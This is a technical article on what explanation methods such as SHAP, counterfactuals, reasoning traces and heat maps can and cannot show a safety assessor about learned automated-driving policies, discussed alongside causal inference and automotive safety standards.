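# Understandability and reproducibility of automated driving decisions: what explanation methods can and cannot show a safety assessor

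## What a safety assessor needs to know about a learned driving policy

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor input, chiefly camera images, into a planned path or into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers train it on recorded driving instead of writing rules for it. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (millions or billions of numbers) until its output resembles what human drivers did in the same situations. The resulting car may drive well, but its weights contain no readable rule for braking when a pedestrian appears. Explanation methods try to recover some of what cannot be read from the weights, using heat maps over the camera image, altered scenes, probes of the network's internal state, or reasons that the system prints as text. Safety assessors, the people and bodies that judge whether the evidence for a vehicle's safety is sufficient,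 need to know whether these methods work.

Suppose a car with such a policy drives along a city street at dusk. A pedestrian steps off the kerb. The car brakes, but about a second late, and stops very close to her. An assessor who has the recording will want to know:

- What did the system respond to? Perhaps the pedestrian, perhaps the brake lights of the car ahead, which came on at about the same moment.
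- Would the same software do the same thing again on the same input?
- Would it brake late in similar scenes, with another pedestrian or slightly less light?
- Does the answer hold for the version on sale, which the developer may have retrained since, or moved to another chip?

An assessor can establish that a car always brakes late without knowing why, or learn why it braked late once without knowing how often this happens. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, lists questions with a different emphasis: how well the vehicle drives in typical situations, how it copes with situations outside its training, how well it falls back to a safe manoeuvre when it cannot operate normally, and whether anyone can find the cause of an accident and make improvements. Only the last question concerns explainability.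 A developer can in principle answer the others by testing the car from the outside.

### Who the assessors are

In Europe and many other places, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. This is a certificate that the type of vehicle, or a system in it, meets rules such as those of UN Regulation No. 185. It is issued by an approval authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands, which approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The authority usually relies on a technical service, a testing organisation it has designated to examine the vehicle and its documents. The United States instead uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply with the federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall later.

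A developer may also have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one part, the developer might claim that the car brakes in time for pedestrians in low light, and support that claim with camera measurements, simulated scenes, track tests and a plan for monitoring the cars after release. An independent auditor checks whether the evidence supports the argument. Crash investigators start from a single event, so of all assessors they have the most obvious use for an explanation of one decision.

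Sources disagree about how much insight into the network safety assessors need. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators need transparency to audit and certify systems, just as developers need it to find bugs. It derives this from general guidelines for trustworthy AI, so the claim concerns what regulators should want rather than what they actually use. The International Transport Forum recommends that developers design AI systems so that someone can explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, but it also suggests that authorities might do better to treat explainability as one factor in a wider accountability framework than as the central part of assessment.

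### What each design leaves open to inspection

The traditional automated car is modular. Perception software finds the road and the objects on it, localisation estimates the car's position, prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers define what passes between these modules, typically a list of objects with positions and speeds, then a set of predicted movements, then a path. For the late stop at dusk, an assessor can check the log module by module: when the pedestrian first appeared in the object list, whether prediction had her staying on the kerb, and whether the planner had the right information but still delayed the stop.

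*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) counts this traceability as the main advantage of modular designs. However, an error in an early module passes to all the later ones, and the hand-designed interfaces discard information that the planner could have used. Traceability is also limited because the perception module is now usually a neural network itself, so an assessor can see from the log that it missed the pedestrian for a second, but not why.

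An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network, or with several trained together for the final driving task. Early networks turned camera pixels directly into a steering command, with no intermediate output to inspect. Current systems have more structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes designs such as UniAD, which still detects and tracks objects, draws a map and predicts movements, but learns to do all of this in ways that improve the plan. Many current systems also output a path instead of a steering angle, and an assessor can check a path for collisions or departures from the road before the car follows it.

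A car's log may not include pedestrians even if the published architecture has a pedestrian detector. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision from auxiliary interfaces. With auxiliary supervision, the developer trains the network on a detection task to help it form useful internal features, and may remove the detection output before release. With an auxiliary interface, the output remains visible while the car drives. Even a visible output can mislead an assessor, because the plan may not depend on it. According to the survey, a jointly trained network may rely heavily on the car's own speed and motion and make little use of the images. Such a car could brake late even if it logged the pedestrian's position correctly and on time.

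A vision-language-action (VLA) driving policy includes a language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) gives the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the images, the vehicle's state and any text instruction, F is a language model that can process images, and H is an action head that converts F's internal state into a driving action. In some designs, the language model produces the action directly. In dual-system designs, the language model handles slow reasoning, and a separate planner, which can enforce physical limits, produces the path.

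NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short reasoning trace that links what is in the scene to a driving decision, and then generates a path of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart. NVIDIA lists human-readable reasons as one advantage of the approach. In the case of the pedestrian at dusk, an assessor could read the trace to see whether it mentions her.

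The written reason may not have determined the car's path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that generates the path draws, at every layer, on the language model's stored internal state for the whole sequence, which covers the images, the car's past motion, the prompt and the written reason. This architecture does not prevent the path from following the images and ignoring the text. NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the reasoning and the action, which suggests that the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

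The path generator also starts from random noise. During training it receives mixtures z = (1 − t)ε + ta, where a is the recorded human action, ε is noise, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). It learns to output the direction from noise to action, a − ε. On the road it follows the learned directions step by step from fresh noise to a path. This method suits driving, where several paths are often acceptable, but the same scene can lead to different paths unless the developer fixes or records the noise.

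Hu and colleagues present VLAs as more interpretable driving policies than the purely visual networks that preceded them. Guan and colleagues are much more cautious, warning that language explanations "can conceal rather than reveal the true action mechanism". The two surveys cover the same kind of system but differ on how far to trust a readable explanation before anyone has tested its connection to the path.

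### Training by imitation, and how developers test the result

Most driving policies learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network outputs a path for each of many recorded moments, and the developer adjusts its weights to reduce the average distance between that path and the one the human drove. The recordings show what the driver did but not why. If human drivers tend to brake for pedestrians when the car ahead is also braking, a network can score well by responding only to the brake lights. Human drivers also rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. A policy that drifts slightly off course therefore soon meets situations the recordings barely cover.

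The result of training also depends partly on chance. Training typically starts from partly random weights and presents the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes these choices. A different seed may produce different weights. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that separate training runs on the same data may therefore yield different results. Two networks with equal average scores could then differ on a scene the assessor cares about.

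Developers test a learned driving policy in two main ways. In open-loop testing, they compare its output with recorded driving without letting it control a car. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and must deal with the results of its own actions. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that Codevilla and colleagues compared the two kinds of score across 45 models, and cautions that a good open-loop result does not necessarily lead to good driving. Guan and colleagues give structural reasons for the gap. An open-loop test scores the policy only in situations that a human driver got into, penalises safe paths that differ from the recorded one, and does not show how other road users would react.

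In the case of the late stop, an engineer can run a new version of the network on the recording and find that it now plans to brake a second earlier. But the recorded images still come from the car that braked late, and the pedestrian still moves as she did in front of that car. The replay therefore tests the network's plan at each instant but can't show how the encounter would have ended. A closed-loop simulation can play the encounter through to the end, but it uses rendered images of the dusk scene instead of recorded ones.

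### Explainability, faithfulness and reproducibility

The International Transport Forum follows the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 in defining explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. It follows the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-3 in defining interpretability as the property that people can assign meanings to the system's elements or features. By these definitions, a network with a unit that responds only to pedestrians is interpretable to that extent, while a network that outputs "slowing for pedestrian" may be explainable. But the Forum's document also uses interpretability to mean the ability to determine how much each input influenced an output, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) uses the two words interchangeably.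 An assessor who reads that a system is "interpretable" therefore has to ask which meaning is intended.

The ISO definition assumes that the factors the system expresses are the ones that actually produced the network's output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation meets this condition. It matters most for reasoning traces and for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the network has made its decision.

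Determinism means that the same software always gives the same output for the same input. The International Transport Forum warns that machine-learning systems may behave differently on identical sensor inputs, and the noise in *Alpamayo-R1* is one way this can happen. Without determinism, an investigator may be unable to recreate a decision. However, determinism does not guarantee similar behaviour on slightly different inputs. A deterministic policy could brake in time for a pedestrian on every replay of a scene but brake late if the light were slightly darker.

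Reproducibility is broader. It means that a decision or test result recurs when somebody redoes something, and a claim of reproducibility must specify whether that is the run, the training, the compilation (the translation of the network into instructions for a particular chip) or the hardware. Guan and colleagues grade published research in a similar way. They separate papers that offer only results, papers that provide the code or weights needed to repeat the evaluation, papers that provide what is needed to repeat the training, and benchmarks stable enough for independent comparison. A laboratory can rerun the network on the dusk recording to establish whether this version does the same thing again, but not how next month's version will behave. This limit affects approval, and the International Transport Forum asks what exactly an authority certifies when the software keeps changing, since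 a later version may be a substantially different system from the one the authority examined.

### Plausible, faithful, safe

Suppose the car brakes at dusk and its log reads "Slowing for a pedestrian entering the road". An assessor might take this as support for any of three claims. The explanation is plausible if a competent driver would accept it as a reason to brake. It is faithful if the pedestrian actually caused the braking. The system is safe in this respect if it brakes in time for pedestrians across the conditions in which people will use it.

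Plausible explanations are easy to produce, especially for a VLA. NVIDIA trained *Alpamayo-R1* on recorded driving for which automatic labelling and human annotators had supplied reasons, so it learned to write what an onlooker would consider a good reason for the manoeuvre. It could write the sentence about the pedestrian while its path was a response to the brake lights ahead. With no car in front, it might write an equally good sentence and not brake. Heat maps have a similar weakness. The International Transport Forum reproduces an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which almost the same part of an image lights up for two different conclusions. A bright patch over the pedestrian could therefore appear whether the policy detects a person and brakes or detects a shadow and carries on.

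A faithful explanation can reveal a defect, such as a car reacting to brake lights instead of a pedestrian, and is then more useful to an assessor than a reassuring explanation would have been. If it shows that the car did react to the pedestrian, she knows this only for one pedestrian on one evening. The safety claim is about how often the car fails over a great many scenes, so she needs tests and driving records to assess it, however good the explanation is.

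Good evidence of safety can also exist without any explanation. Many designs add a separate safeguard, such as an emergency brake that acts regardless of the path the learned policy has planned. Guan and colleagues note that such safeguards can mask weaknesses in the policy. An assessor who repeatedly sees the car stop in time therefore has evidence about the vehicle but very little about the policy, which becomes a problem as soon as the developer changes the safeguard.

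## What each type of explanation can establish in principle

Whether a car braked because of a pedestrian is a causal question, and an assessor can collect a great deal of evidence without being able to answer it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels. For the late stop at dusk, they are:

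- Association, written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. In the recorded scenes where a pedestrian steps off the kerb, how often does the policy brake?
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x. If an engineer edits the pedestrian out of those scenes, how often does the policy still brake?
- Counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ are what happened. The pedestrian stepped out and the car braked. Would it have braked if she had stayed on the kerb?

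Evidence from one level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. For example, a policy that has learned to respond only to the brake lights ahead will still brake in most of the recorded scenes with a pedestrian. More recordings of the same kind will repeat the pattern. To find out whether the policy responds to the pedestrian or the brake lights, an engineer has to produce scenes that contain one but not the other.

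Pearl uses a medical example to distinguish counterfactuals from interventions. A drug trial can show how often a drug helps, but nobody can rerun the trial on a patient who took the drug to see how she would have fared without it. An engineer can rerun a driving network, however, if the log contains the exact input and any random noise, and the software is deterministic. Running it on the logged images with a pedestrian edited out shows what the network would have output without the pedestrian.

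Editing the pedestrian out of the images doesn't show what would have happened on the street without the pedestrian. If the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb, the driver ahead might not have braked, leaving no brake lights to respond to. A policy that responds only to brake lights would still brake on the edited images, where the lights remain, but the car would probably not have braked on the street. Both answers are correct, so an assessor has to specify whether she is asking about the network or the street.

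*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals (2023)* reports Maudlin's objection that the two upper levels are not distinct, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Pearl replied that the levels differ in how much one has to know, since interventions require knowing only which variables affect which, not the exact form of the causal laws. The dispute matters little for a driving network, because its weights supply that exact form, but nobody knows the exact form of the causal laws that govern what happens on the street.

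The levels also apply to methods that look inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to several such methods for language models. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as "pedestrian", from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, which is an association, but the network may not use it to plan the path. If researchers switch off part of the network and the braking changes, they have evidence from an intervention, though only for the scenes they tested. Other parts may be able to produce the same behaviour. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the internal state as a list of features, few of which are active at once, but does not show that this is the only such list.

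A reasoning trace that usually matches the manoeuvre shows only an association between the two. Testing for a causal link requires changing the text or the scene and observing what the car does.

### Shapley values

An attribution method gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. The best-known one with a mathematical justification is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value from game theory. Shapley's problem was how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. In SHAP, the players are the network's inputs and the proceeds are its output. For input i,

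φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, T runs over every subset that leaves out i, and v(T) is the output when only the inputs in T are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. The second is the change in output from adding i to T. The score is therefore the average change in output from adding i when the inputs become known one at a time in random order.

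*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index (2019)* sets out that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known; inputs that play the same role get the same score; an input that never changes anything gets zero; and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. The theorem assumes that somebody has already chosen v, the function that gives the output when only some inputs are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* stresses that the theorem leaves this choice open, so it does not show that SHAP scores are uniquely correct. A camera network always receives a full image, so "the output when the pedestrian is unknown" has no obvious meaning, and the analyst has to choose what to put in the pedestrian's place.

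*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the scores depend on how removed inputs are filled in. To adapt its example to driving, suppose the policy brakes if and only if it sees a brake light, and that in the data, brake lights and pedestrians always occur together, in half of all scenes. When both are present, the car brakes, which counts as an output of 1. The average output is 1/2, so the remaining 1/2 is divided between the scores for the brake light and the pedestrian.

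In the observational version, the analyst fills in an unknown input with values that occur alongside the known inputs in the data. Knowing that the pedestrian is present then makes the brake light certain, which raises the output to 1. The pedestrian therefore scores 1/4, the same as the brake light, although the policy does not use the pedestrian input. In the interventional version, the analyst draws the unknown input from its overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs, so the pedestrian scores 0 and the brake light 1/2. Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version measures how the function's output depends on its inputs. They say Lundberg and Lee proposed the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute.

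### Two policies with the same scores

Even the right version of SHAP can fail to show a difference between two driving policies that determines whether a pedestrian is safe. Suppose policy A brakes if it detects a pedestrian or a lead car's brake light, while policy B brakes only if it detects both. An unknown input counts as absent, and an output of 1 means braking.

| Inputs present | Policy A | Policy B |
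|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 0 |
| Brake light only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian's Shapley value when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake light's Shapley value when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under policy A, the pedestrian raises the output from 0 to 1 if she comes first in the ordering and changes nothing if she comes second. Under policy B, the reverse is true, so her effect averages to 0.5 under both policies. The same calculation gives the brake light's scores.

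An assessor who has only the scores would conclude that the two policies treat pedestrians alike. She might also read 0.5 as a sign that each policy responds to a pedestrian even when there is no car ahead. That would be a dangerous mistake for policy B, which drives on towards the pedestrian in that case.

Suppose the assessor then edits the pedestrian out of the scene. Policy A still brakes and policy B does not, so the pedestrian was necessary for B's braking but not for A's. This result is easy to misread as evidence that B responds to pedestrians and A ignores them. The safety question is whether a pedestrian is sufficient to cause braking. To test that, the assessor has to remove the brake light and leave the pedestrian in, in which case A brakes and B does not.

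Choosing a different v doesn't solve the problem. The analyst could average over unknown inputs instead of treating them as absent. If pedestrians and brake lights each appear independently in half of all scenes, the pedestrian then scores 1/8 under policy A and 3/8 under policy B. The score is higher under policy B even though that policy ignores a lone pedestrian. Policy A brakes in three out of four scenes anyway, which leaves a smaller difference to divide between the inputs.

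The difficulty also arises outside yes-or-no policies. *Shapley Sets (2023)* gives the example of the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and have a mean of zero. When all three inputs equal 1, they get the same score, but changing x₂ or x₃ alone affects the output twice as much as the same change in x₁.

One remedy is to report scores for combinations of inputs as well. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values (2026)* explains that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy between inputs, and describes extensions that can. For two inputs, the extra term is v(both) − v(pedestrian) − v(brake light) + v(neither). This term distinguishes the two policies, since it is −1 for policy A, where either input is enough, and +1 for policy B, where both are needed. However, the number of combinations doubles with every input, so a scene with 20 objects has more than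 a million subsets.

### The impossibility theorems

A toy example shows that a method can mislead, but not how general the problem is. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; first posted as a preprint in 2022) proves that every attribution method that is both complete and linear can mislead. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, usually an average over other inputs. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

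The theorems assume that the set of models the network might be is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input in question and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorems also assume that the baseline includes inputs from outside that neighbourhood, as an average over a dataset normally does.

The assessor then wants to use the scores to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way, for example whether it brakes harder if the pedestrian is slightly closer. Whatever rule she uses to read the scores, there are models for which she does no better than guessing. In the worst case, her chance of detecting the behaviour when it exists plus her chance of ruling it out when it doesn't is at most 1, which is the total she would get by tossing a coin.

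An example with a single input shows why. Suppose braking strength runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the pedestrian's distance. At 15 metres the policy brakes at 0.6, and its average over the data is 0.2. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference, 0.4. But a policy that brakes harder as the pedestrian gets closer can have these two values, and so can one that brakes less. The score depends on the output at one point and an average over distant points, but the assessor wants to know how the policy behaves nearby. With more inputs, linearity causes the same problem, because one can add to the model a function that is zero around the present scene but not elsewhere, which changes the scores but not the policy's behaviour in similar scenes.

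This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people about real driving networks. A method might do well on the networks that engineers train, but its mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to show it by experiment for each kind of network and each question.

The theorems also leave several approaches open. If the model is linear, the scores do describe its behaviour. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of tiny changes to the input, but not necessarily of larger ones, such as removing a pedestrian. An assessor who can state her question precisely can run the model many times on altered inputs and count the outcomes. So many repetitions would be impractical on a test track, but they are feasible for a network on a computer if someone can produce realistic altered scenes.

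Running the model on altered inputs can also produce a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to a scene that changes the decision. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the functions that a model could be, given its output on one input. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows them to a less complex set, in a sense taken from learning theory. By this standard, a single counterfactual or gradient explanation is uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable. SHAP scores, whether observational or interventional, are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

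Suppose an engineer shows that the car would not have braked without the pedestrian in the image. This establishes a fact about the network, which may be all a crash investigator needs. But if the output can change abruptly between similar images, that fact doesn't show how the car would respond to a pedestrian half a metre to the left. It is informative about such cases if the developer can show that the output changes only gradually with the input. For gradients, Günther and colleagues also prove that it helps if the developer can guarantee the explanation across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave the consequences for images to later work.

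### What four safety standards require of an explanation

These results concern what explanations can show about a network. Assessors also have to compare them with the evidence that safety standards ask for. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, try to do this systematically. The researchers, all NVIDIA employees, drew on four documents:

- ISO 26262 (2018), on hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It contributes mainly the order of the development stages.
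- ISO 21448 (2022), on hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short. It calls for identifying triggering conditions, the circumstances of a scene, such as glare, that set off a failure.
- AMLAS (2021), guidance from the University of York on building a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which treats explainability as a property relevant to safety.

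The older ISO standards fit learned systems poorly. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 was not written with data-driven AI in mind, and that ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria without defining them for AI functions. The NVIDIA paper lists the source clauses for 11 criteria, and nine of those criteria cite ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in preparation when Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote.

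Most importantly, the standard requires the developer's safety analysis to identify the faults, weaknesses and errors in the chains of cause and effect that lead to hazardous behaviour. In such a chain, a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI component, which produces an error that spreads through the system until the vehicle does something hazardous. For the late stop, the chain might run from low light, to a network that handles low contrast badly, to a pedestrian missed for a second, to late braking.

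None of the four documents prescribes an explanation method, so Priyadershi and colleagues turned the documents' clauses into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life. Hazard identification has four: a directed chain of causes, a measured size for each effect, control of confounding (the brake-light problem), and a list of triggering conditions. Incident investigation also has four: locating the fault, distinguishing the root cause from its symptoms, classifying the trigger as known or new, and supporting an update of the safety case. The three criteria for data management concern whether the training data cover the triggering conditions, and the three for runtime monitoring concern warning signals while the car drives. Safety requirements and verification have two each, and model development has one.

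They then scored six classes of method. They count SHAP and Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, as correlational. Counterfactual explanations and the reasoning traces of VLAs each form their own category. The two causal methods are structural causal models and causal tracing. A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each variable. Causal tracing follows causes through a system.

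The scores depend only on the form of a method's output. A method scores 2 points on a criterion if its output always contains what the criterion requires, 1 point if the output may contain it, and 0 otherwise. On the directed chain criterion, a structural causal model scores 2 because it consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation scores 1 because it suggests one path at a time. SHAP scores 0 because its output is a ranked list, which has no arrows.

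| Method class | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues subtract the best non-causal method's points from the best causal method's and divide by the maximum possible. If the gap is at least 30%, they conclude that the stage requires a causal method. In hazard identification, the structural causal model gets all 8 points and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, gets 3, so the gap is 62.5%. Incident investigation and data management each have a gap of 50%. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages, and at one of these, model development, reasoning traces score higher.

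Any threshold up to 50% picks out the same three stages as 30% does, and lowering any one score by a step doesn't change the verdicts either. Structural causal models and causal tracing are still far from practice. Neither appears at any stage in the two surveys of explanation methods for driving that the paper uses to map current research.

### The pilot on 1,996 clips

Scores for the form of an output don't show whether its content is right. A diagram whose arrows all point the wrong way would still meet the criterion for a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this, and tested three of the six methods in practice on one NVIDIA VLA.

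The researchers used 1,996 clips of real driving and degraded the images in seven ways: brightness, darkness, Gaussian noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor, each at several severities. Including the clean versions, there were 79,840 cases. For each, they recorded how far the VLA's planned path moved and whether its reasoning trace changed. They were especially interested in silent failures, where the end of the path moves by more than a metre but the trace stays the same.

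SHAP ranked the applied degradation among its top five features in 52.9% of the silent failures examined. This is a weak test of SHAP, because SHAP explained a separate model fitted to predict how far the path would move, not the driving network itself. That model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in that movement (R² = 0.119).

A simple comparison of clean and degraded clips showed that all seven degradations affect the path, but the causal method missed some of them. Its discovery algorithm, which draws arrows between variables by testing which are statistically independent, connected only brightness, darkness and noise to the change in path. With a looser statistical threshold it also connected fog, but it never connected motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. The researchers attribute the missing arrows to the test's lack of statistical power.

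In one silent failure, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal in an over-bright image, and its path moved by more than 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model registered the brightness only because the data contained a label for it, which a crash investigator would not have. The anomaly the model had learned to detect was a downstream symptom. When the researchers tried to infer the cause from its downstream effects alone, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% they would have scored by always naming the most common cause. The rubric requires causal methods for incident investigation, but the one they tried could not yet identify causes.

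### How far the argument holds

The 19 criteria are so far a careful proposal from one company. Its researchers scored the methods themselves, and outside experts have not yet repeated the scoring. The researchers propose a blind rating by two or three outsiders and promise to downgrade any verdict the outsiders contest.

How "causal" is interpreted matters more. Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards' requirement for cause-and-effect analysis in Pearl's sense, as calling for interventions and counterfactuals. They acknowledge that this reading is their choice and that others would favour causal methods less. An engineer could reasonably take the clause to mean a well-argued account of how a failure comes about. She could draw the causal chain herself and support each link with different evidence, such as a camera measurement for the first and a simulation for the last. The standard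 requires the safety analysis to contain the chain, but this doesn't imply that a single explanation method must output all of it.

The rubric also rates methods by the form of their output, whereas Joshi and colleagues judge a claim by the evidence behind it. These two standards can disagree. If an algorithm draws a causal diagram from recorded driving alone, the arrows rest on associations plus assumptions, and Pearl gives an example of a diagram whose assumptions no data could confirm or refute. The simple comparison of clean and degraded clips looks like an intervention in Pearl's sense, because Priyadershi and colleagues applied the degradations themselves, although they describe the comparison as correlational. They found all seven effects with this analysis.

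Their claim that SHAP is associational for mathematical reasons is also too strong, because it holds only for the observational version. Janzing and colleagues show that the interventional version averages the output with some inputs set and the rest drawn from their usual distribution, so E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]. That is evidence at Pearl's second level, intervention. SHAP still produces a list that shows no causal links, and it still can't distinguish policy A from policy B when unknown inputs count as absent.

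But Janzing and colleagues state that they intervene only on the function's inputs and make no claim about causes outside the computer. This seriously limits what a safety assessor can learn from the method. Low light might delay braking because the network handles dark images badly, or because drivers ahead brake later at dusk and the policy follows their brake lights. Interventions on the network's inputs can reveal the first cause but not how the drivers ahead behave. *Causal Shapley Values (2020)* extends the method to causal relations between features in the real world, but using it here would first require a causal model of the traffic at dusk.

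## Experiments on heat maps and attention maps

A heat map is an attribution drawn over the camera image, with bright colours marking the areas that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. For the late stop at dusk, an assessor might receive a heat map in which the pedestrian is bright and the rest of the street is dark. The impossibility theorems don't settle whether such a map correctly shows what influenced a particular driving network's output, but researchers have been testing this by experiment since 2017.

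### How to compute a map for a steering network

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, describe a network small enough to serve as an example. It passes a camera image of 80 × 160 pixels through five convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The last of these layers has 64 filters and produces 64 coarse pictures of the scene, called feature maps, each a grid of 10 × 20 cells. Later layers turn these maps into one number, u, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when the car drives straight and grows as the turn gets tighter.

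To draw a gradient map, an engineer runs the network on the image and works backwards through the layers to find ∂u/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the steering output u changes with each pixel value xᵢ. The map shows the size of these rates. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) contains typical examples. For one network, the bright pixels lay on the lane markings. For another, which took short video clips as input, they also lay on other vehicles and their shadows.

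Grad-CAM works with the feature maps instead of the pixels:

1. Run the network and keep the last convolutional layer's feature maps, A¹ to A⁶⁴.
2. Work backwards only as far as this layer, and average ∂u/∂Aᵏ over the 200 cells. The result is a weight wₖ for each feature map.
3. Add up the weighted maps, Σₖ wₖAᵏ, and set negative values to zero.
4. Enlarge the 10 × 20 result to the size of the image.

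Step 3 comes from image classification, where only evidence in favour of a class matters. For steering, if positive u means left, the map keeps only the regions that push the car to the left, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation with −u to see those that push it to the right. For a policy that outputs a path, she also has to decide which of the path's many coordinates to explain.

Grad-CAM also needs a last convolutional layer whose cells still correspond to places in the image. Many current planners are transformers, which exchange information between image patches at every layer and combine images from several cameras with text and data on the car's own motion. An engineer can apply the formula to the internal state of the patches, but after this mixing, the patch over a pedestrian may also hold information about the brake lights ahead. Some designs block the backward calculation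 altogether. Xiaomi EV's *Discrete-WAM* (2026) replaces the image with entries from a fixed codebook. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the entry unchanged, so there is no useful gradient from the steering back to the pixels.

An attention map shows numbers that the network itself uses. Kim and Canny's network gives each of the 200 cells a score sᵢ, based on the cell's content and a memory of earlier frames. It converts the scores into weights αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which add up to 1, and multiplies each cell's content by its weight before computing the steering. The map is the grid of weights, enlarged eightfold and blurred.

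Later layers may ignore what a cell contains, however large its attention weight, so a weight of 0.3 does not mean that the cell accounts for 30% of the steering decision. Transformers are also harder to interpret because they have many attention maps. *Discrete-WAM* has 18 layers with 16 attention heads each and predicts 40 future actions, so a single picture of its attention averages 11,520 sets of weights.

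### The first tests on driving networks

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) studies PilotNet, NVIDIA's early network for steering from a single front camera. The method averages the feature maps in each of the five convolutional layers, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. It uses no gradients. A region is bright in the resulting map if filters respond to it at every layer.

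The maps looked sensible, with highlights on lane markings, the lower edges of parked cars and the grass beside an unmarked road. However, the calculation leaves out PilotNet's last three layers, which turn the detected features into a steering command. A map could therefore highlight an object that the network detects but does not use for steering.

The researchers checked this by shifting parts of the image sideways. They first shifted only the regions above a brightness threshold on the map, widened by 30 pixels, then only the background, and finally the whole image. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering output almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

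This evidence from intervention addresses the concern about the last three layers, at least for typical images. It is less precise than the maps look. The highlighted objects all moved together, so the test can't separate the effect of a lane marking from that of a parked car. The 30-pixel margin also included a good deal of the surrounding road, and the researchers did not report a comparison with randomly chosen regions of the same size. A median over 200 images gives little information about the unusual scene that matters to a crash investigator.

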